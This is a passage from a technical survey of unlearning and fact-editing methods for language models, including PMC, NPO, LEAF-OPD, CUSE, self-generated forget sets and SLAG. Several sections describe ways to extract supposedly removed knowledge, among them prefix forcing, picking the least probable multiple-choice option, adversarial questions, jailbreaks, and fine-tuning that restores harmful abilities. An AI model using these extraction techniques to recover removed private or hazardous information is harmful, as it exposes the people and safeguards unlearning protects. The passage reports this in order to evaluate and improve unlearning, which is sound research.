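Scholten and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-1.5, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12b-it on all of TOFU, then tried to make the models forget a tenth of the dataset's authors (400 questions). They compared PMC with gradient ascent, GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO, training on the reply "I don't know", and DPO with such replies as the preferred answers. They tried 100 combinations of settings for each method and ran each combination with five random seeds. For Gemma, they ran each combination once and left out DPO and NPO to limit computation. The equal tuning makes this comparison fairer than the one between NPO and BS-T or BS-S.

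Their measure of unlearning is one minus the average overlap with the target responses on the original and paraphrased questions. Utility is the average overlap with correct answers to questions about the retained authors, real authors and general facts. On all three models, PMC reached combinations of unlearning and utility that no other method matched. When the other methods moved a model far from its fine-tuned version, it lost much of its utility.

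A model can score higher on the unlearning measure than one that never learned the answers. Before fine-tuning, when the models had never seen the invented authors, they scored 0.58, 0.75 and 0.66. PMC aims for 1, which would mean no overlap. Scholten and colleagues defend this target by defining unlearning as the removal of information from a model's outputs. They also argue that a single retrained model is a poor standard, because repeated training runs can produce quite different models. Aiming for 1 is reasonable when the answer is a private detail, but a high score is then little evidence of whether the model resembles one that never learned the answer, a question they leave open.

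After PMC, the outputs mostly became hallucinations, gibberish or generic refusals such as "The answer is not available". The reward does not specifically favour refusals. Llama typically ended its answer immediately, and an empty answer earns the full reward because it shares no words with the original. A hallucination can also earn the full reward, which would be a serious flaw if a model that had to forget a real person invented details about them instead. Scholten and colleagues suggest that future rewards could penalize hallucinations and gibberish or favour refusals.

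On Llama, with 20 samples per question, the rewards reached the maximum within 50 training steps, or two passes through the data, as the theorem predicts. Phi-1.5 needed at least 10 samples per question to reach the maximum, and with 10 it took until the eighth pass. With fewer samples, it settled on answers with lower rewards. This fits the second row of the table, where good answers exist but are too rare to be sampled reliably. Sampling at a higher temperature improved unlearning on Phi-1.5, probably because it produced unusual answers more often, but temperatures above 1.5 reduced utility. On all three models, utility also fell when the answers to the forget questions collapsed, then quickly recovered.

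General knowledge held up fairly well. The table gives accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and on MMLU:

| Model | ARC-Easy, base model | ARC-Easy, after PMC | MMLU, base model | MMLU, after PMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Gemma-3-12b | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.69 |

The base models had not yet had the TOFU fine-tuning, so that step may account for part of the losses.

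Greedy decoding can miss leaked answers, so Scholten and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each forget question from the Llama models and kept the one that overlapped most with the target response. PMC leaked much less than NPO, SimNPO and DPO, and DPO reproduced a few target responses in full. Training on "I don't know" also looked safe until the researchers made the model begin its answer with "The answer is:". It then leaked substantially on most questions, while PMC still leaked very little. Each result comes from a single run, and the test measures shared words, so it would miss a leak phrased in entirely different words.

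### The trace that suppression leaves

If unlearning makes the correct answer unnaturally improbable, an attacker may be able to recover it by looking for the least probable answer. Suppose a model gives three options in a multiple-choice question a probability of 0.33 each and the fourth 0.01. A model that had never learned the answer would have no basis for rating one option so far below the others, so the fourth option is probably the removed answer.

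Scholten and colleagues tested this with 84 TOFU questions that ChatGPT had converted to multiple choice with four options. The correct option was a rephrasing of the target response. They scored each option by the probability the model assigned to its wording and always picked the least likely one. After NPO, this strategy was often right when one option had a very low probability, but there was no such pattern after PMC.

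The damage also affected unrelated text. A model made to forget that John Doe is a carpenter should still be able to use the word "carpenter" elsewhere. Scholten and colleagues took words from the forget set that also occur in Wikipedia passages and compared their probabilities with those from a model fine-tuned only on the retained authors. NPO lowered the probabilities by 0.12 on average, and some fell from nearly 1 to 0. With PMC, the differences were small and centred on zero. Both tests used Phi-1.5 with one random seed, and the researchers call the multiple-choice result "first empirical evidence".

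Neither test included BS-T or BS-S, so it is unclear whether the charge applies to suppressing several confident answers at once. Before unlearning, most of a TOFU model's likely answers contain the right information, so suppressing them makes several wordings of it less likely. A rephrased correct option could then stand out even more for its low probability, because nothing specifically suppresses false options that the model never found likely. The trace would be weaker if the model's likely answers included many false ones, since these would also become less likely. On TOFU, the first effect seems more likely to dominate. Both methods scored zero on the Harry Potter books, which shows at least that they can reduce knowledge far below a retrained model's level.

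But suppression does not always leave this trace. In *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026) apply an NPO-style loss only to the words that contain the answer, such as a person's name, and separately train the model to say that it doesn't know. They tested Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles images and text, on MLLMU-Bench, a benchmark about invented people with photographs. Among four options, the model ranked the correct one last 24% of the time, close to the 25% expected by chance. It ranked the correct one first 16% of the time, still somewhat below chance. An attacker who discarded the model's first choice and guessed among the other three would be right 28% of the time, compared with 25% for blind guessing.

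PMC may leave a different trace. If a model answers ordinary questions fluently but gives empty or garbled replies about one person, an outsider can guess that someone made it forget that person, even without learning what it forgot.

### Grading answers token by token

PMC evaluates each answer as a whole, so the feedback doesn't show which words revealed the information. On-policy self-distillation gives feedback on every token. It uses two copies of the same model: a "student" that is trained and a frozen "teacher" that receives an extra instruction, for example to refuse politely because the question concerns private information.

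The student answers the question without the instruction. At each position, both copies compute probabilities for the next token, given the words the student has written so far. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's by reducing the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_v q_v \log \frac{q_v}{\pi_v}$$

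Here *q* is the teacher's distribution, $\pi$ is the student's, and *v* ranges over tokens. Suppose the only possible first words are "Hsiao" and "I", as in "I can't answer that". If the student gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the teacher gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the divergence is 1.76. It is zero when the two distributions agree. After training, the student should refuse without needing the instruction.

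Pang, Deng and colleagues (2026) found in *LEAF-OPD* that the teacher's guidance often fades after the first few tokens. When asked where an invented author was born, the teacher refuses if it writes its own answer. But if the student has already begun to state the birthplace, the teacher tends to continue the sentence. To measure this, they compute how much the instruction lowers the log-probability of each token in the revealing answer. They count a teacher as good if the average drop exceeds 1, both over the whole answer and over its second half. A drop of 1 makes a token about 2.7 times less probable. If the teacher falls short, they first fine-tune it briefly on examples of refusals.

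This preparation can matter a great deal. On TOFU with Llama-2-7B, when the roles of *q* and $\pi$ in the formula were reversed, the student's overlap with the target responses was 0.003 with a good teacher and 0.74 with a poor one. The form shown above reduced the overlap to 0.04 with the same poor teacher.

Pang and colleagues compared LEAF-OPD with a wide range of methods, including gradient ascent, NPO and preference optimization (PO), which here means training on refusals. With 1% of TOFU's authors to forget, Llama-2-7B gave these results:

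| Method | Overlap on forget set | Forget quality | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.99 | 0.000004 | 0.62 |
| Retrained | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.48 | 0.007 | 0.60 |
| NPO with retain loss | 0.50 | 0.003 | 0.60 |
| PO | 0.18 | 0.003 | 0.63 |
| LEAF-OPD | 0.003 | 0.014 | 0.69 |

LEAF-OPD has the best forget quality and utility of the methods tested. But its forget quality is a p-value of 0.014, which is low enough to distinguish the model from a retrained one at the usual threshold of 0.05. The overlap is far below the retrained model's because the LEAF-OPD model refuses instead of guessing. On Qwen3-8B, LEAF-OPD again led on these measures, but overlap on the retained authors dropped from 0.91 to 0.68.

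On RWKU, a benchmark about real celebrities, LEAF-OPD cut the average overlap on questions to be forgotten from 76.9 to 16.0. The next best method, ReRULE, which uses reinforcement learning, cut it to 24.2. On neighbouring knowledge, LEAF-OPD scored 77.1 and ReRULE 74.1, compared with 87.6 before unlearning. LEAF-OPD's overlap was 5.9 on direct questions but 29.2 on adversarial ones, so some of the information could still be extracted.

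LEAF-OPD did less well on MUSE's news articles. It reduced recall of the unwanted text below the retrained model's level, but it scored only 32.5 on knowledge to retain, compared with 55.0 for the retrained model. Pang and colleagues rank it first among the methods that met their criteria, which require only that this score be above zero.

*CUSE* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adapts self-distillation to models that answer questions about images. A single answer can mix content to remove with content to keep. For example, a model that must forget who someone is should still be able to describe their clothes. CUSE finds the sensitive words by replacing the person's face in the image and the details in the question that identify them, then measuring how much less probable each word of the answer becomes. A word whose probability drops sharply gets up to three times the training weight of one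 whose probability doesn't drop.

With 5% of the people in MLLMU-Bench to forget, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave these results:

| Method | Accuracy on forget set | Accuracy on retain set | Overlap on forget set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 59.2% | 60.7% | 0.65 |
| Gradient ascent | 38.4% | 37.4% | 0.43 |
| NPO | 33.6% | 43.6% | 0.36 |
| ASRU | 30.4% | 50.6% | 0.36 |
| CUSE | 11.2% | 60.5% | 0.13 |

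ASRU combines reinforcement learning with changes to the model's internal activity. CUSE removes much more of the targeted knowledge than ASRU does, and it loses almost no accuracy on retained people. The ablation is also good evidence for training on fresh answers. With a fixed set of answers, forget-set accuracy hardly changed and ended at 57.0%. With fresh answers and equal weights for all words, it fell to 24.0%, and weighting words unequally lowered it further to 11.2%.

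An accuracy of 11.2% is well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The model must therefore be refusing some questions or avoiding the right option, and an attacker could exploit that avoidance. Refusal has a weakness too. When Chen and colleagues removed the suppression loss from their method and kept the self-distillation, the model still refused open questions well but picked the right option 50% of the time when forced to choose, compared with 16% under the full method. The teacher also completed answers that the student had begun to leak, so they remove the target's tokens from the teacher's distribution before training on it. Without that step, forced-choice accuracy was 22%. Both the suppression loss and this masking require a written copy of the answer, which PMC was designed not to need.

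## Using the model's own answers as the list of what to forget

TOFU comes with a forget set, but a developer who receives a deletion request may have only a person's name. Several groups of researchers therefore prompt the model for information about the person or subject, use its answers as the forget set, and then apply an unlearning method to remove that information. BS-S and PMC also train on a model's own answers, but they start from a given set of questions.

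*Reveal and Release* (Xie, Teng and colleagues, 2025) argues that outside data can fit a model's knowledge badly. The data may leave out things the model knows, which then survive unlearning, or include things that have little to do with the target, and training on these can damage other abilities. *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (Yamashita, Yamanaka and colleagues, 2025) notes that information about a person is hard to collect because it is usually spread over many training documents. For hazardous subjects, expert labour could also cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

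Asking the model has its own drawbacks. It creates a written collection of the material to be removed, and it misses anything the model has learned but doesn't output when prompted.

### Ways of asking

Xie and colleagues search for instructions that draw out as much as possible. Their method, Reveal-and-Release, starts with many candidate prompts, and a small neural network learns to predict which of them will score well. The score combines relevance and diversity. For toxic language, relevance is a toxicity rating. For programming, it is the share of problems that the model's code solves. Diversity is the Vendi score, computed from the similarities between answers:

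$$v = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big)$$

The $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities, divided by the number of answers. For two answers, the score is 1 if they are identical, 1.38 if their similarity is 0.8, and 2 if they have nothing in common. The best prompt generates answers for the forget set, and the next search favours answers unlike those already collected. Three rounds produced 89,497 samples for toxicity and 1,009 for programming.

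The score may favour relevance more than intended because it is a weighted harmonic mean, $(\alpha/v + (1-\alpha)/\tau)^{-1}$, where $v$ is diversity and $\tau$ is relevance. With $\alpha$ = 0.5, $v$ = 50 and $\tau$ = 0.5, the score is 0.990. Doubling diversity raises it only to 0.995, while doubling relevance raises it to 1.96. Diversity hardly matters unless $\alpha$ is close to 1 or the two parts are on similar scales. The winning instructions for toxicity were similar, which fits this reading. The first was to "generate" a toxic and insulting response, and the second was to "provide" one.

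Yamashita and colleagues ask for facts in a fixed form, the triplet, which consists of a subject, a relation and an object. Their method does the following:

1. Ask the current model for triplets about the target, such as (Harry Potter, defeated, Voldemort). The program starts every line with the name, so the model has to keep supplying facts.
2. Ask the original model whether each triplet is true, and drop those it rejects.
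3. Have the original model express each remaining triplet in ten sentences.
4. Train against the words after the name, using GA or NPO.
5. Train against longer passages that the original model wrote when asked to "Tell me about Harry Potter".

The method repeats the first four steps as the model changes, but collects the longer passages only once. Yamashita and colleagues use greedy decoding for these passages because they want sentences in which the model has high confidence.

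Zhu and colleagues build their forget set from a textbook written by a language model. Given only the name of a field, the model lists ten subfields, then 20 points per subfield for each of four audiences, from primary-school pupils to doctoral students. It writes five chapters on each of these 800 points. The forget set is the 20,000 longest sentences from the resulting 4,000 chapters. GPT-4o-mini writes the textbook in the main experiments, but in a further experiment the model that will undergo unlearning writes it.

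### Whether a model's own list works better

In Reveal-and-Release, Xie and colleagues train a small add-on module on the forget set, which makes the model better at the unwanted behaviour, and then subtract the module's weights from the model to remove the material. They then add a module trained on retain data and subtract a new forget module, repeating these two steps if necessary.

On Llama-3-8B, this lowered the toxicity score on difficult prompts from 0.73 to 0.30. The best of five competing methods, Ext-Sub, reached 0.44. But the full method differs from its competitors in both its data and its repeated rounds. To isolate the data, Xie and colleagues subtracted a single module and chose the weights so that toxicity ended up about equal:

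| Forget data | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.73 | 7.2 |
| Existing prompts and replies | 0.32 | 10.4 |
| Same prompts, model's own replies | 0.34 | 7.8 |
| Other prompts, model's own replies | 0.34 | 9.6 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better. With the same prompts, the model's own replies caused much less damage. This is good evidence for the claim about mismatched data, although the choice of prompts clearly matters too.

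The model's own answers had a smaller advantage over outside data on the task of finding people's names in a text. When both had produced the same amount of forgetting, average F1 (which penalizes both missed names and false alarms) on the other types of name was 0.28 with the model's own answers and 0.23 with outside data, down from 0.46 originally. Repeated rounds raised it to 0.49 while further reducing F1 on people, so the rounds contributed more than the choice of data on this task.

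The programming results were the opposite. After one subtraction based on its own code, the model solved 5.3% of programming problems and 59.6% of mathematics problems, an ability it was supposed to keep. One subtraction based on existing solutions did better on both, with 1.9% and 65.2%. The full method eventually reached 0.3% and 65.1%. All three tasks concern abilities or behaviour, so they provide little evidence about whether a model can list the facts it knows about a person.

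The triplet method addresses that question more directly. Yamashita and colleagues tested it on 30 real people, one at a time. They blanked out either the name in a description or a fact about the person, and counted only the blanks that the original model had filled correctly, so every score except general ability starts at 100%. These are the results for Mistral-7B with GA:

| Forget set | Target's name | Target's facts | Others' names | Others' facts | General ability |
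|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia article | 0.0% | 0.0% | 9.3% | 12.4% | 45.0% |
| Model's own passages | 0.0% | 0.0% | 17.0% | 33.1% | 51.0% |
| Model's own triplets | 80.1% | 23.9% | 83.5% | 95.9% | 61.3% |
| Triplets and passages | 0.0% | 0.0% | 69.8% | 84.0% | 59.1% |

General ability was 62.2% before unlearning. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern, and combining triplets and passages preserved 70.3% of other people's facts, while using the Wikipedia article preserved 20.6%.

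Replacing Wikipedia's prose with the model's own helped somewhat. Most of the improvement came with the model's triplets, which differ from a Wikipedia article in form as well as source. They are short, and training suppresses only the words that state the fact. The dataset already includes triplets from Wikidata, a public database, and training on those in the same way would have provided a control. Without it, the experiment can't separate the benefit of asking the model from the benefit of precise targets. Yamashita and colleagues also stopped training as soon as the test scores reached zero, but a developer who had only a name to work from would not have those scores.

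*From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) reports a less favourable result. It tests DirectQA, a method in which the model writes questions and answers about a person and keeps those it verifies itself. With gradient ascent (GA) on Llama-2-7B, DirectQA lowered the score for knowledge to forget only from 0.678 to 0.675, while two other forget sets lowered it to 0.596 and 0.570. DirectQA caused a larger drop, from 0.690 to 0.667, in the score for neighbouring knowledge, which the model should have kept.

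The textbook experiment is the most informative because Zhu and colleagues swapped the writers. They used one unlearning method, Representation Rerouting, which alters a model's internal activity on the forget set. The score below is half the percentage drop in accuracy on the subject minus half the percentage loss on general tests, so higher is better.

| Source of the forget set | Mistral-7B, biosecurity | Llama-3-8B, biosecurity | Mistral-7B, Harry Potter | Llama-3-8B, Harry Potter |
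|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 21.5 | 21.4 | 32.6 | 33.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 29.0 | 18.1 | 32.4 | 34.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.7 | 12.7 | 32.3 | 34.0 |
| Expert selection or novels | 29.4 | 26.3 | 31.2 | 29.4 |

Mistral's own biosecurity textbook worked almost as well as the expert selection, lowering Mistral's accuracy from 67.5% to 27.2%, close to chance. Llama 3's own textbook lowered that model's accuracy only from 71.0% to 53.1%.

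Llama 3 forgot more with Mistral's text than with its own, and Llama 3's textbook was also the least effective one for Mistral. This suggests that a close match with the model's knowledge isn't decisive, and that the quality of the writing seems to matter more than who wrote it. Safety training may have made Llama 3 vague about a hazardous field, though Zhu and colleagues don't test this. On Harry Potter, where safety training is less likely to make a model vague, text from all three writers worked about equally well.

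GPT-4o-mini's textbooks worked better as forget sets than excerpts from the novels in every comparison, whichever unlearning method was used, but the expert texts on biosecurity worked better than the textbooks in five of six comparisons. A good forget set evidently doesn't have to contain the original text, but expert selection still helps in a specialized field.

### Keeping only a chosen use

In *Exclusive Unlearning*, by Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), the developer specifies what the model should keep, such as the ability to answer medical questions, and the model should forget everything else. To get the material to forget, they give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and it makes up a 64-token user message and then a 128-token reply. Training makes the model's predictions on this text as uncertain as possible, while ordinary training on medical instructions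 preserves the ability to keep.

The forgetting objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\log \pi_\theta(x)\big] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, u) - T\log V$$

where *u* is the uniform distribution, which gives every token the same probability, *T* is the length of the text and *V* the size of the vocabulary. The last term is constant, so lowering the left side moves the model towards the uniform distribution. With next-token probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.06 and 0.04, the divergence starts at 0.52 and reaches zero when each token has 0.25. Unlike GA on a target response, this objective determines where the freed probability goes, so no single alternative should come to dominate.

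The equation holds only if training accounts for how changing the model changes its samples. If a program applied GA to samples drawn at a temperature of 1 and treated them as fixed text, the updates would cancel out on average, as they do in BS-S. To work as described, the program must directly reduce the divergence from the uniform distribution.

After training, the model produces gibberish when asked about most other subjects. A separate check replaces the output with a fixed refusal when the model's predictions are close to uniform, so the safety results measure the model and the check together. Sasaki and colleagues tested four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on harmful requests, including jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safety training. On Llama-3.2-1B, the success rates of two sets of jailbreaks fell from 52.5% and 51.1% to 0.0% and 0.3%. The rates were 21.0% and 22.9%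 after unlearning from 40,000 harmful examples, and 6.7% and 5.3% after preference training with DPO. Average accuracy on medical multiple-choice questions barely changed, from 0.367 to 0.361.

Other abilities disappeared, as intended. The 7-billion-parameter model's score on school mathematics problems fell from 71% to 0.4%. More seriously, when Sasaki and colleagues then trained one of the models on 400 ordinary instructions, attack success rose to about 40%. They conclude that the method suppresses harmful abilities without fully erasing them.

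They also compared the model's own text with samples from Wikipedia and from a broad collection of web and other texts, using the same training settings. The model's own text led to the most forgetting. This supports using the model's own text, although text that resembles a conversation may have an advantage when the test consists of conversations.

### Confident answers or a varied sample

Yamashita and colleagues use greedy decoding because it produces confident answers, while Xie and colleagues reward variety. The argument for confident answers is that users are most likely to see them, and that an improbable answer may be a slip. But in the earlier example with five possible answers about a novelist, greedy decoding would return "She writes in Mandarin", because "Mandarin" is slightly more probable than "English" after "She writes in". The forget set would then contain one false sentence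 and none of the three English answers, whose combined probability is 0.71.

Four random samples would include at least one of the English answers 99% of the time. But if a rarer wording has a probability of 0.01, fifty samples would miss it about 61% of the time. Raising the temperature helps find such wordings, but it also produces more errors and off-topic text. Unlearning then needlessly suppresses statements the model would almost never make, or damages knowledge that nobody wanted to remove.

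Repeating the questions during training makes greedy decoding produce a wider range of facts, because once the triplet method has suppressed the most likely ones, others take their place. For Jesus Christ, the list began with Christianity and Bethlehem and later included depictions in art and translations of the Bible. Even so, it covered only 38% of the tested facts that Mistral knew and 43% of those that Llama knew. When Yamashita and colleagues asked separately about each relation on a published list, such as birthplace or occupation, coverage rose to 88% for Mistral and 87% for Llama.

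Forgetting was complete with either list, but the longer one did less damage. Llama retained 86% of its facts about other people with the longer list, compared with 70% with the shorter one. A plausible explanation is that a short list removes the facts it omits only through spillover, which also affects facts about other people.

The models' confident answers were not always accurate. Although the original model had checked every triplet, GPT-4 judged only 69% of Mistral's and 55% of Llama's to be true. Using GPT-4o for the check raised both figures above 96%, which is unsurprising because the judge was such a similar model. With the list checked by GPT-4o, Llama retained more facts about other people (83% instead of 70%), but Mistral retained fewer (79% instead of 84%). Filtering for truth is also imperfect because a person may well want a model to forget a false claim about them.

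The textbook experiments give mixed evidence on whether varied text helps. Zhu and colleagues measured variety by how much the texts' wording overlaps. Generating text through the full sequence of subfields, audiences and points reduced overlap in all three subjects, compared with asking only for chapters on the field. The average score rose from 14.2 to 17.8 on biosecurity and from 21.7 to 28.1 on Harry Potter, but only from 16.9 to 17.3 on cybersecurity. With RMU, the least varied biosecurity text worked better on both models.

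Sasaki and colleagues varied the sampling itself, again on Llama-3.2-1B. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded:

| Sampling | Plain harmful questions | With jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.7 | 30.9% | 21.6% |
| Temperature 1.0 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Temperature 2.0 (main setting) | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Temperature 5.0 | 22.6% | 7.6% |
| Temperature 2.0, no cutoff | 28.1% | 61.6% |

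Except in the last row, the model could choose only among the 100 most likely tokens at each step. That cutoff matters a great deal at high temperatures. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.5 and 100,000 others share the rest equally. At a temperature of 2, the model would pick the likely token only 0.3% of the time without a cutoff, and 76% of the time with it. Without a cutoff, samples at high temperatures are mostly noise, and the researcher can learn little from them about what the model knows.

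Sampling worked well across a wide range of settings, but not when it was very conservative or very noisy. Shortening the invented user's message from 64 tokens to 16 raised the success rate on one set of jailbreaks from 0.0% to 33.0%, while shortening the replies had little effect.

Much of the benefit of variety may therefore come from asking about more things, which does not require unusual answers. The list of relations raised coverage even with greedy decoding. BiForget, the method in *From Domains to Instances* (2026), combines several kinds of variety. It starts from seed topics, probes for less obvious knowledge, rephrases individual statements and varies the temperature. It stops when further text adds too little new meaning to be worth generating.

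A fair comparison of confident and varied answers would use the same model, questions, filter, amount of text and unlearning method, and change only how the model's answers are sampled. It would compare the damage at equal levels of forgetting, and test forgetting with wordings not used to build the list. Sasaki and colleagues come closest, since they change one setting at a time. But they did this on one small model, did not include greedy decoding, and report only attack success for each setting. Their goal also makes stray samples nearly harmless, because the model is supposed to lose unrelated knowledge anyway. For a developer who wants to remove knowledge of a single person, that loss is the main drawback of sampling too widely.

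## Beliefs as targets when facts are edited

Unlearning can count as successful if the model refuses, says it doesn't know or gives a different answer. An edit succeeds only if one particular answer replaces the old one. *MQuAKE* (2023), a benchmark for editing, treats an edit as a change of object in a subject–relation–object triplet, $(s, r, o \to o^*)$. For example, if an edit changes the language Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes in from English to Mandarin, the model should also answer that English readers need a translation. Earlier evaluations mainly checked that the model recalled the new fact and left unrelated facts unchanged, so they could miss a model that repeats the new fact but ignores its consequences.

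Editing and related training methods use a model's confident answers in three ways. An edit can replace the confident answer. Some researchers have also picked the replacement from the model's other likely answers. Self-training reinforces the confident answer instead.

### Replacement answers from the model

De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021), in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, describe an edit by an input *x*, the prediction *y* that the model prefers, and an alternative *a* that it should prefer afterwards. In their example, a model answers "Namibia" when asked for Namibia's capital, and the edit changes this to "Windhoek". Their method, KnowledgeEditor, trains a second network to compute the change in the model's parameters from *x*, *y*, *a* and the gradient of the loss on *a*. It solves

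$$\min_\phi \sum_{\hat{x}\in P^x} \mathcal{L}(\theta';\hat{x},a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(\theta,\theta') \le m$$

Here $\phi$ is the second network's parameters, $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are the model's parameters before and after the edit, and $P^x$ is the input and its paraphrases. *C* is the sum of the KL divergences between the original and edited models' predictions on other inputs, and *m* is the largest sum the researcher allows. The model's existing predictions are therefore targets too. KnowledgeEditor is designed to preserve even the wrong ones, because developers may already have tested and analysed the model's behaviour.

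According to Hase and colleagues, whose 2021 paper builds on this method, De Cao's team took the alternative answers from the same beam search that produced the original prediction. That makes an edit easier, because the model already gives the new answer a relatively high probability. If "English" has a probability of 0.70 and "Mandarin" 0.20, "Mandarin" overtakes "English" once its logit rises by more than ln(0.70/0.20) = 1.25 relative to that of "English". An answer with a probability of 0.001 would need a rise of 6.55.

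Such an edit also may not correct anything. If the model is wrong, the next answer in the beam may be wrong as well, and the switch still counts as a success. On zsRE, a set of questions about facts from Wikipedia, Hase and colleagues found that edits to an answer from the beam succeeded 97.4% of the time, while edits to the correct answer succeeded 94.5% of the time. Edits to the correct answer therefore failed more than twice as often. They conclude that earlier work overestimated how well editing repairs mistakes.

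### Testing for belief

Hase and colleagues also asked whether the models had anything stable to edit. They used RoBERTa-base and BART-base, models of roughly 100 million parameters, after training them to judge statements or answer questions. Their notion of belief is deliberately undemanding and allows for degrees. They tested for it by consistency:

| Test | Dataset | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer to a paraphrase | zsRE | 69.5% |
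| Same answer to a paraphrase | Wikidata5m | 25.8% |
| Correct on an entailed statement | LeapOfThought | 85.6% |
| Consistent with the contrapositive | LeapOfThought | 16.5% |

The entailment score measures how often a model that correctly judges one statement, such as that a viper is a vertebrate, is also right about a statement that follows from it, such as that a viper has a brain. By the contrapositive, a model that denies that vipers have brains should also deny that they are vertebrates, but the models rarely did so.

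The low score casts doubt on the high one. A model can be right about both vertebrates and brains because it learned two separate facts. If it judged the statements independently and got five in six of the main ones right, it would follow the contrapositive about 17% of the time, almost exactly the rate Hase and colleagues found.

On zsRE, paraphrase consistency was 91.8% when the model's answer was correct and 61.4% when it was wrong. This complicates fixing mistakes, because a model that answers a question wrongly often gives a different answer when the question is reworded. Hase and colleagues conclude that the models had belief-like qualities only to a limited extent.

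### The SLAG objective

SLAG, which stands for sequential, local and generalizing, is their training objective for an improved version of KnowledgeEditor. The loss for one edit has five weighted terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1 L_{\text{new}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{para}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{entailed}} + \lambda_4 D_{\text{local}} + \lambda_5 D_{\text{random}}$$

The *L* terms reward the right answers to the edited input, its paraphrases and the statements it entails. The *D* terms are KL divergences that penalize changes on other inputs. $D_{\text{local}}$ covers inputs that resemble the edited one but are logically independent of it, such as one about where a person studied when the edit concerns a prize she won. $D_{\text{random}}$ covers random inputs. For the sequential part, the researchers sum this loss over successive edits, each starting from the parameters produced by the previous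 one.

They compared SLAG with KnowledgeEditor and with plain gradient descent on the new answer, and tested the model after one edit or after ten. "Kept" is the share of other predictions that stayed the same.

| Method | zsRE, edit succeeded | zsRE, kept | Wikidata5m, edit succeeded | Wikidata5m, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *One edit* | | | | |
| Gradient descent | 99.4% | 74.7% | 98.1% | 58.6% |
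| KnowledgeEditor | 84.7% | 71.6% | 74.6% | 53.6% |
| SLAG | 94.3% | 80.5% | 87.6% | 63.5% |
| *Ten edits* | | | | |
| Gradient descent | 82.7% | 40.5% | 56.8% | 26.4% |
| SLAG trained on single edits | 0.1% | <0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| SLAG trained on ten edits | 87.6% | 47.2% | 58.3% | 27.8% |

Plain gradient descent was the most reliable way to install a single answer, though SLAG did less damage. Making ten edits was much harder, and an editor trained only on single edits failed completely. With ten edits, even the best method changed more than half of the other predictions on zsRE, and on Wikidata5m it kept only 7.4% of the answers to similar but independent questions. Gradient descent still did better than SLAG on the two true-or-false datasets. After ten edits on FEVER, a set of factual claims, SLAG had reduced the model's accuracy by 12 points, while gradient descent had not reduced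 it at all.

Correcting wrong answers with SLAG made models' answers more consistent, raising agreement across paraphrases from 61% to 95% on zsRE and from 25% to 85% on Wikidata5m. Editing worked less well for entailed statements. The edited models got 75.5% of these right, not significantly better than the 72.5% for gradient descent, and the term meant to improve this score had no clear benefit.

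### Belief graphs

Hase and colleagues drew belief graphs, with statements as nodes, to see how edits spread. They used a standard optimizer to flip the model's judgment of one statement, then drew an arrow from it to every other statement whose judgment changed.

| | FEVER | LeapOfThought |
|---|---|---|
| Statements | 10,444 | 8,642 |
| Arrows | 1.88 million | 9.71 million |
| Correct verdicts spoiled, worst 5% of edits | at least 211 | at least 2,752 |
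| Transitivity | 66.6% | 24.4% |

An average edit changed about 180 other verdicts on FEVER and over 1,100 on LeapOfThought, or 13% of the dataset. Transitivity measures how often editing A changes C when editing A changes B and editing B changes C. Hase and colleagues would expect 100% from a logically consistent model. In the parts of the graphs they inspected, the individual connections looked essentially random.

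The graphs depend on the editing method as much as on the model. An imprecise update will change many answers, whether or not the model had connected them beforehand. An arrow also appears only when the verdict changes, so a drop in probability from 0.51 to 0.49 produces one but a drop from 0.95 to 0.55 does not.

Later work on much larger models measures other things, so its results can't be compared directly with these percentages. It does suggest that an implanted fact can spread further, at least with a different editing method. Before that work, some of the same researchers questioned whether anyone could say what a correct edit looks like.

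### Why the right result is hard to define

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, point out that editing inherits the problem of belief revision, which philosophers have debated for decades. They list twelve open problems, several of which concern what should follow from a new fact. If a model learns that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots, both could be American, both Canadian, or both something else, and there is no accepted theory of how probable each should become. Stranger edits are harder still, since nobody can list what would follow if the moon were made of cheese, but extreme cases like this are useful for testing whether a method can change any belief at all.

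The conclusions a new fact supports also depend on what the model already believes. Suppose someone has seen every object in the world except one, and every raven so far was black. Learning that the last object is a green apple proves that all ravens are black. If billions of objects were still unseen, the same apple would be almost no evidence. Two rational agents can therefore draw different conclusions from the same observation, but editing benchmarks mark a model's conclusions as wrong without checking its other beliefs.

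An edit such as "The Space Needle is in London" comes without a source or any surrounding conversation. A person would want to know who said so. Developers want a model to accept their corrections but resist a user's false claims, and the usual format of one input and one output does not distinguish the two.

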